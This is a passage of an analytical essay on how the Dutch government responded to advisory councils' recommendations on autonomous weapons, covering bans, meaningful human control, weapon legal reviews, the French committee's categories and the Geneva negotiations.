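The ban is the most important entry, and "in full" overstates how far the ministers accepted it. Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022) wrote that the definition of the banned weapons must not be so broad that it covers the Goalkeeper or the Patriot missile system, nor so narrow that the ban has no practical effect. They also wanted every state that develops such weapons to join, and they reserved the right to research fully autonomous weapons that an enemy might use. These concerns are reasonable, but the ministers did not propose their own definition, so they accepted a ban without settling which weapons it would cover.

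They treated meaningful human control in much the same way. They called the councils' criteria, such as the type of target, the duration and the area, a good basis for regulation. But they declined to endorse a definition, because a missile over open sea requires a different degree of control than a fight in a crowded town. They also agreed with the councils that, in practice, the phrase is about "the role of human judgment". That brings the Dutch position closer still to the American one, although the councils had chosen "control" in 2015 because they thought it was a stricter requirement than "judgment".

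### Is there a Dutch military rule?

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. In the Netherlands, a special advisory committee carries out this legal review, and the defence minister then decides whether the armed forces may use the weapon. The committee publishes its advice, except for commercially or operationally sensitive parts.

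This procedure can stop a weapon, but it existed before the councils' first report, so it does not show that they changed a rule. The councils wanted the reviewers to use meaningful human control as a benchmark, but the ministers did not clearly promise that. The minister makes the final decision. In 2022 the ministers said they would explore giving the review committee a statutory basis, which implies it had none.

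Dutch forces have binding rules of engagement, which the government sets for each mission and counts as part of the wider loop. The rules could, for example, forbid a commander to use a certain weapon near a town. But they last only as long as the mission, and the ministers did not promise that they would require any particular degree of human control.

The full Dutch text of the government's 2022 letter, *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, comes closest to a new internal rule in its passage on explainable AI. The defence ministry was developing standards for documenting how an algorithm works, the choices behind it and how forces use it, and commercial software would have to meet them. These standards could matter a good deal to suppliers, but they cover documentation and auditing, not when a drone may attack.

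The ministers called their letter the new starting point for policy, but they cited no standing order requiring meaningful human control over weapons. A later instruction may have imposed that requirement. Judging by the letter, by mid-2022 the advice had led to a diplomatic position and some purchasing standards, but not to a senior review like the Pentagon's.

The letter uses the phrase "meaningful human control" most firmly when it discusses the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research. The fund does not support lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions in attacks on people. This rule binds anyone seeking a grant, and it is stricter than the answer Dutch ministers gave parliament in 2016 because it concerns control over selection and attack. But it does not stop a government from paying for such a weapon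 with its own money.

### The French committee's line

The French committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons and conditionally accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions. The Dutch councils borrowed this second category for their 2021 report, relying on an article by Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer in War on the Rocks.

As the councils describe it, the category lies between automatic weapons, which repeat simple preset tasks, and fully autonomous ones, which guide themselves entirely and learn. A weapon in the middle may judge whether a situation meets the criteria its programmers gave it. Three conditions keep it there:

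- It cannot change those criteria by itself.
- It cannot start using lethal force without human intervention.
- It has technical safeguards against misuse and failure.

The Dutch councils' summary covers the committee's categories but not the minister's decision on them, so it cannot show which conditions became French policy.

The line can be criticised for depending on a narrow definition. If a weapon is fully autonomous only when it guides itself entirely and learns, a government can reject the whole class without giving up anything it owns or plans to buy. The councils place the Harpy in the middle category, whose members supposedly cannot start using lethal force without human intervention, but the drone finds and attacks radars without human approval. It meets the condition only if launching it counts as the intervention, and by that standard almost any weapon would qualify. PAX's *Keeping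 Control* (2021) warned that European states define these weapons differently, which can lead to misinterpretation, so a promise to reject "fully autonomous" weapons means little until the government defines them.

The best reply is the Dutch ministers' argument about their own ban that a broad definition would cover missile defences that have protected crews for years, and that states that own them would refuse to sign. Banning weapons that rewrite their own criteria also has some value, because it rules out such weapons before anyone depends on them. The argument about missile defences justifies excluding the Goalkeeper, which defends a ship under its crew's supervision, but not a drone that searches for targets on its own and that nobody can recall.

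### From national positions to Geneva

Hoekstra and Ollongren sorted the countries in the international talks into four groups. Some thought existing law was enough, and some wanted only to clarify it. Others wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons and put obligations on the rest, while the most ambitious wanted to ban a large number of autonomous weapons. The Netherlands had long wanted only clarification, but the 2022 reply moved it towards a ban combined with regulation.

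This two-part approach existed before the Dutch and French advisers supported it. The International Committee of the Red Cross had already called for a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also opposed any use of autonomous weapons against people, whereas the Dutch councils would allow their use against combatants under meaningful human control. The advice probably influenced the Dutch position more than it influenced the proposal itself.

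The Dutch ministers wanted to pursue the ban through the conventional weapons convention because the main military powers belong to it. But the convention works by consensus, and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, wrote that certain states kept blocking moves towards negotiation. Some governments and campaigners preferred a separate treaty, like those on landmines and cluster munitions, but the ministers doubted that one without the major powers would work. The UN secretary-general had called for legally binding rules by 2026. Austria's ambassador repeated that deadline at a meeting summarised in Digital Watch's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

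Governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules but left open whether they will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Hoekstra and Ollongren noted in 2022 that a political declaration or a code of conduct had already been suggested several times in the talks instead of a new protocol.

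The legal force of any new rules matters most for the Dutch advice. The councils asked for a protocol because it would bind the states that joined it, including the Netherlands. A political declaration could contain the same wording but leave every government free to ignore it. The Dutch government chose to pursue the ban through an international agreement, so the ban it promised to support depends on other governments, which the Dutch parliament cannot hold to account.

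### What a duty to reply adds

The Dutch record contains unusually good evidence that advice influenced policy, much better than similar wording or close dates. In July 2021 the Dutch government told parliament that its position rested largely on the 2015 report and that it would review the position after the next one. It did so, and announced the change of position in its reply to that next report.

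Parliament also influenced Dutch policy. In 2019 the lower house passed a motion calling for a binding agreement on new potential weapons of mass destruction, among which it included autonomous weapons. In May 2021 Salima Belhaj, a D66 member, proposed a treaty to regulate autonomous weapons, which could include a ban on fully autonomous ones. Ministers had rejected fully autonomous weapons since 2016, so supporting a ban on them was a fairly small change.

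Waiting for advice can also delay a decision. In a debate on Belhaj's proposal, recorded by the Tweede Kamer, a member complained that the minister had put off explaining how the government's view of human control related to the proposal's specific points until the new report arrived. Now that it had, the member asked what the minister thought of a ban.

A duty to reply makes refusals public. Anyone can read that the ministers would not support compulsory publication of weapons reviews, and why. Members of parliament can also question the specific positions in the reply. The clearest statement of Dutch policy, that people need not control the moment when a weapon selects and attacks a target, was missing from the first reply. The government gave it only when a party asked about the issue directly.

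Ministers have to give a reason for refusing advice, but they can accept it without yet settling the definition, the responsible official or the deadline. Parliament would have learned much more from the Dutch replies if the government had named, for each recommendation it accepted, the order or contract term that would put it into effect and who could waive it.

Even a simple date makes it easier to check whether a government has followed a recommendation. The 2015 report recommended a review after five years, and the government requested one in time. The 2021 report recommended an update "in good time", and the ministers promised to request it at the next key moment. Neither wording sets a deadline, so nobody can tell whether the request is late.
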